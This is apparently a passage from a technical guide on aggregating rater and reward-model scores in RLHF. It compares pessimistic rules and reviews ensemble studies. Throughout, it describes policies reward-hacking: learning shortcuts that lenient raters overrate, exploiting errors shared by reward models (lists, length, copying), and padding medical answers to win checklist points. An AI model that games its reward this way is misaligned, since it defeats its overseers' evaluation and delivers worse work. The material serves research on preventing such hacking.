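A prior limits how far trust can move, but a team can also do without trust weights and combine the scores by a fixed rule that is hard to please. A generous rater then has no weight to gain, and the agent can't shift any weights by choosing which work to submit. Four rules need no estimate of trust:

- **Lowest score:** The reward is the lowest score that any rater gives. This assumes that at least one rater won't overrate a bad output, and that none badly underrates good ones.
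- **Mean minus spread:** The reward is the average score minus a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance. This assumes that raters disagree more about overrated outputs than about good ones.
- **Median:** The reward is the middle score, or the average of the two middle ones. This assumes that fewer than half of the raters are wrong in the same direction.
- **Unanimous approval:** An output earns a reward only if every rater approves it. This is the lowest-score rule for raters who only say yes or no, and it makes the same assumptions.

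### The three raters under each rule

The next table applies these rules to invented scores from raters A (0.70 for honest work, 0.20 for the shortcut), B (0.60 and 0.30) and C (0.90 and 0.95). One column adds a hostile rater who gives honest work 0.10 and the shortcut 0.40. The last column instead adds two more raters like C. Each cell shows the rewards for honest work and the shortcut, in that order. The spread rule subtracts one standard deviation, and a rater approves anything they score 0.5 or higher.

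| Rule | A, B and C | With a hostile rater | With two more like C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20 |
| Mean minus spread | 0.61, 0.15 | 0.28, 0.17 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Median | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.90, 0.95 |
| Unanimous approval | Yes, no | No, no | Yes, no |
| Plain mean | 0.73, 0.48 | 0.58, 0.46 | 0.80, 0.67 |
| Weights learned from reward, in the long run | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.90, 0.95 |

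With the original three raters, every fixed rule gives honest work a higher reward than the shortcut. Under the lowest-score rule, B's score sets the reward for honest work and A's score sets the reward for the shortcut, so C's score never determines either reward.

The hostile rater makes the lowest-score rule favour the shortcut, because honest work now earns that rater's 0.10 while the shortcut still earns A's 0.20. The median still scores honest work well above the shortcut. Unanimous approval rejects both outputs, so the agent learns nothing about which is better.

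Two more raters like C give the lenient raters a majority, and the median then favours the shortcut. Using the lowest score would prevent this, however many such raters were added. The plain mean also still counts against the shortcut, because it reflects the size of each rater's preference. A and B score the shortcut much lower, while each rater like C prefers it by only 0.05. It would take 17 such raters to reverse the mean.

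The lowest score therefore works however many raters overrate the shortcut, as long as one accurate rater marks it down, but a single rater who underrates good work can make it fail. The median tolerates errors in both directions, but only from a minority of raters. The second-lowest score is a compromise that ranks honest work above the shortcut in all three columns. It tolerates one hostile rater but needs two raters to mark the shortcut down.

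None of these rules helps if all the raters make the same mistake. If A and B also gave the shortcut 0.95, unanimous approval would reward both outputs equally, and all the other rules would rank the shortcut higher. Such an error can't be detected from the scores alone (see the section on gold checks).

The lowest-score rule also works only if raters use the same scale. Otherwise, the harshest rater will set the reward for everything. Subtracting each rater's average score first would help, and in this example it would also neutralise the hostile rater. The lowest adjusted score would be −0.15 for honest work and −0.25 for the shortcut. Dividing by each rater's standard deviation as well would remove that difference. With only these two outputs, every rater's scores would become +1 and −1, and the lowest score from A, B and C would be −1 for both outputs.

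Under a cautious rule, the agent still has an incentive to choose its raters. Leaving a rater out can raise the lowest score but can't lower it, so an agent would gain by submitting work when A and B are away. The team still has to decide who rates each output.

### Reward-model ensembles in 2023

Researchers have mostly tested these rules on ensembles, which are groups of reward models trained for the same job. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for the true reward and trained five smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers. The five had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between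 human annotators.

They then optimised a language model against the ensemble using best-of-*n* sampling and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers, here up to 12,500, and the ensemble picks one. To combine the ensemble's scores, they compared using the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

In best-of-*n* sampling with small reward models, all three rules improved the final true reward over a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimising the mean eventually lowered the true reward, but using either of the two cautious rules did not.

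PPO was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced the problem but removed it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. When Coste and colleagues optimised the five models' mean score with noisy labels, the variance among the models grew about 2.5-fold during training, compared with about 20% under the variance penalty. The larger growth suggests that the policy was exploiting individual models that overrated its answers.

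The reversed labels were scattered at random, so they didn't train the reward models to score one particular shortcut highly. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, making 25 reward models per task and model size. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

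Reward models trained on comparisons learn only the difference between two responses' scores, so two models may add different constants to their scores for the same prompt. Taking the lowest or median score across the models would then be meaningless. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

They used best-of-*n* sampling to summarize Reddit posts and measured how often a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the original language model. With the largest reward models used in the ensembles, the win rate was 85.3% for the average single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. Both ensembles used the mean score. The choice of aggregation rule made little difference. The mean was usually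 at or near the top, and the lowest score did slightly better only with smaller models on this task.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five ways the trained policies got undeservedly high scores from every reward model in an ensemble. A dialogue assistant put about half of its answers in list format, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the original post. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. The reward models all gave these features high scores, so a cautious rule had no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that a policy can move far from the training data, into regions where all the reward models make the same error.

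The 2024 paper *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* reduces the computation an ensemble needs by attaching several small output layers to one shared language model, and it uses the lowest of their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that this design has a drawback, because models with the same pretraining are more likely to share errors.

### Pessimism since 2025

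Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three of these rules are versions of one formula. They imagine an adversary who changes the raters' weights to make an output look as bad as possible, but pays a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values. With *K* equally weighted raters, the resulting reward is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\ln\Big(\frac1K\sum_{m=1}^{K}e^{-r^{(m)}/\beta}\Big)$$

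When *β* is very large, the adversary can hardly move the weights, so the result is close to the mean score. As *β* approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is lower than the mean by the variance divided by 2*β*.

The adversary gives each rater a weight proportional to exp(−score/*β*). This is the trust formula from the previous section with its sign reversed, so the rater who scores an output lowest gets the most weight. The adversary recalculates the weights from scratch for each output, so no rater accumulates trust. At a *β* of 0.2, C gets 12% of the weight for honest work, which receives a reward of 0.70, and 1.4% for the shortcut, which receives 0.32.

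The variance version can give an answer a lower score than any rater does. With the same *β* and the usual sample variance, it gives the shortcut 0.07, although the lowest rater score is 0.20. Hahami and colleagues warn about this, but still recommend the variance version for small ensembles because it needs fewer statistics from the data. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five models. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the formula on a language model.

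Another theoretical paper, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), supports plain averaging. It proves that training on a substitute reward works well if that reward is close enough to the true one, and uses this to explain why averaging reward models reduces reward hacking. But averaging brings the reward closer to the true one only to the extent that the models' errors differ.

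*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which four language models, including the one being trained, judged answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The reward was the average logarithm of the probability that each model gave to "Yes". This is more cautious than averaging the probabilities. If three evaluators put "Yes" at 90% and the fourth at 1%, the ordinary average is 68%, but the average logarithm corresponds to 29%. Accuracy improved at first, but as training continued it fell while the reward kept rising.

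Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared the rules directly on a small scale. Five judges chose the best of 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems:

| Rule | Correct answers chosen, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on how the judges' errors vary together | 13 |

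These differences are too small to show that any rule is better or worse than the mean. The test also used a weak language model that answered only 3% of the problems correctly, so many sets of 32 answers contained no correct one to choose. The gain from using five judges instead of one was 2.8 percentage points, averaged over all the single judges.

Some recent methods build caution into a single reward model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), Xu, Kang and colleagues repeatedly use a reward model to select the highest-scoring of several answers, then train it to score the selected answers lower relative to ordinary ones. The model must still predict the human preferences in its training data, which stops it from lowering every score. On summaries of Reddit posts, this raised the selected answers' win rate against human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. But if the human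 preferences are lenient towards a shortcut, the reward model has to reproduce that leniency. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that another form of pessimism can improve best-of-*n* sampling, though the proof uses a deliberately simplified and unrealistic theoretical model.

Pessimistic aggregation is therefore most justified when some raters catch problems that others miss. The published comparisons don't establish that taking the lowest score generally works better than taking the mean, and using raters that make different errors seems to matter at least as much as how their scores are combined.

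### When strong points compensate for a serious failure

With a weighted average, C's generosity can offset A's and B's objections. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied the same kind of compensation among the criteria in a checklist. An AI judge checked medical answers against many criteria, and the policy could earn back points lost for missing an urgent decision by adding easy advice that nobody had asked for. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both criteria that doctors had written for the case.

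The paper's alternative sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit. A separate AI judge then scored the answers for appropriateness, using doctors' criteria that training had not used:

| Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage of the detailed criteria |
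|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Trained on groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the way they were combined was part of the problem. Even with grouping, the model's appropriateness remained well below its starting level. The experiment combined criteria rather than raters, so it supports requiring unanimous approval from raters only by analogy.

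Another paper called *CARE*, from 2026 and different from the one discussed earlier, uses a narrower veto. It combines the ordinary quality criteria as usual but sets the reward to zero if an answer breaks any of its rules against reward hacking. This veto can cover only the tricks that someone has written a rule for. A policy can also learn behaviour that the veto permits, as one did in Williams and colleagues' booking conversations.

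### What caution costs

The lowest score discards everything that the other raters know. Suppose a panel has two raters like the careful one in the gold-check example (who accepts 80% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones) and one like the lenient rater (98% and 80%). If their errors are independent, the panel gives these results:

| Rule | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted if the lenient rater passes them all |
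|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 95% | 30% | 36% |
| Unanimous approval | 63% | 3% | 4% |

Unanimous approval rejects more than a third of the good work. If all the errors are random, Gupta and Joshi's formula implies that the majority vote preserves slightly more of the training signal (66%) than unanimous approval does (60%). Unanimous approval is more useful when the policy can learn to trigger the lenient rater's mistakes, because the policy's work would still need approval from both careful raters.

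Cautious rules also favour bland outputs, because raters tend to agree on them. Suppose the reward is the lowest of five unbiased raters' scores, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 for a plain answer and 0.20 for an unusual one. The lowest of five normally distributed scores is on average about 1.16 standard deviations below the true quality, so the unusual answer has to be about 0.17 better to get the same average reward.

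Penalising the spread of scores can lower an output's reward when one rater likes it more. If three raters give an answer 0.5, its reward is 0.5. If one of them is an expert who notices an original idea and raises their score to 0.95, the mean rises to 0.65, but the mean minus one standard deviation falls to 0.44. The lowest score and the median would both stay at 0.5, so with either of them the reward wouldn't change.

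Under the lowest-score rule, the strictest rater gets a veto even if the strictness is unjustified. A rater who gives everything 0.10 would shrink the differences in a four-person average by only a quarter, but would remove them completely under this rule unless someone else scored even lower. Raters also have different preferences, so one who dislikes detailed answers could prevent everyone else from getting them.

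Xu and colleagues similarly warn that too much pessimism underrates good policies and excludes them from training. How cautious a team should be depends on whether it is worse to reject good behaviour or accept bad behaviour. An agent that deletes files needs a stronger veto than one that suggests titles for a story.

### Combining caution with evidence about raters

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested RaRE, a hybrid method that gives judges different weights and also reacts to disagreement. Their paper, *Judging the Judges*, has the same title as the 2024 study of judges' guessing habits mentioned earlier. Two AI judges score each answer from 1 to 5, and RaRE gives more weight to a judge that concentrates its probability on one score. If the judges disagree about an answer by more than a set amount, RaRE gives it the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, so the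 policy learns nothing from it.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with this method and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Using only the better of the two judges gave a score of 0.339. Weighting both judges by confidence gave 0.330, and also dropping disputed answers raised this to 0.364. On GPQA science questions, the full method scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant.

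Dropping too many answers seemed to do harm. In a separate test with another pair of judges, the model scored 0.314 when no answers were dropped, 0.330 when about 5% were, and 0.251 when about 14% were, which was below the untrained model's 0.266. Dropping only 2% gave 0.273, lower than with none dropped, so some of this variation may be chance.

RaRE's weights measure confidence, and a lenient judge can be confidently wrong. Dropping disputed answers would stop C from teaching the shortcut, but it would also discard A's and B's objections, whereas taking the lowest score would let those objections determine the result. The paper warns that the method could discard cases where only one judge notices a safety problem.

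Another possible hybrid uses learned weights that can only reduce a rater's influence. In the three-rater example, each rater would start with a third of the weight, and the others would not receive any weight it lost. If the trust rule still learns from reward, this only delays the problem. In calculations, not experiments, C keeps its third while A and B lose almost all of theirs, and the shortcut earns more than honest work after about 81 rounds instead of 58.

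If the team lowers weights only when raters fail gold checks, C would lose influence and honest work would keep its lead. Mistaken reductions would mostly lose information, which is usually the less harmful error as long as other accurate raters remain. But they would accumulate. An acceptable rater with a 5% chance of failing each test has a 64% chance of failing at least one in 20. The team would therefore need a way to restore a rater's original weight after new gold checks, without raising it further.

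A team could also screen raters with gold checks and then use the lowest score from those who pass. The lowest score can still be reliable when some raters are lenient, but not when one is hostile. Gold checks can detect a hostile rater with relatively few items, because good gold items are usually plentiful. If 90% of the gold items are good, a team needs about 21 items to get the 19 good ones required to tell a rater who rejects 20% of good work from one who rejects 50%. The equivalent test for leniency needs about 190 items.

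In the panel with the hostile rater, this screening would restore the rewards to 0.60 for honest work and 0.20 for the shortcut, even if C passed. The team would still need enough bad gold items to confirm that at least one remaining rater recognises each known shortcut. It should also keep the panel small, because five raters who each reject 20% of good work would together veto about 67% of it if their errors were independent.
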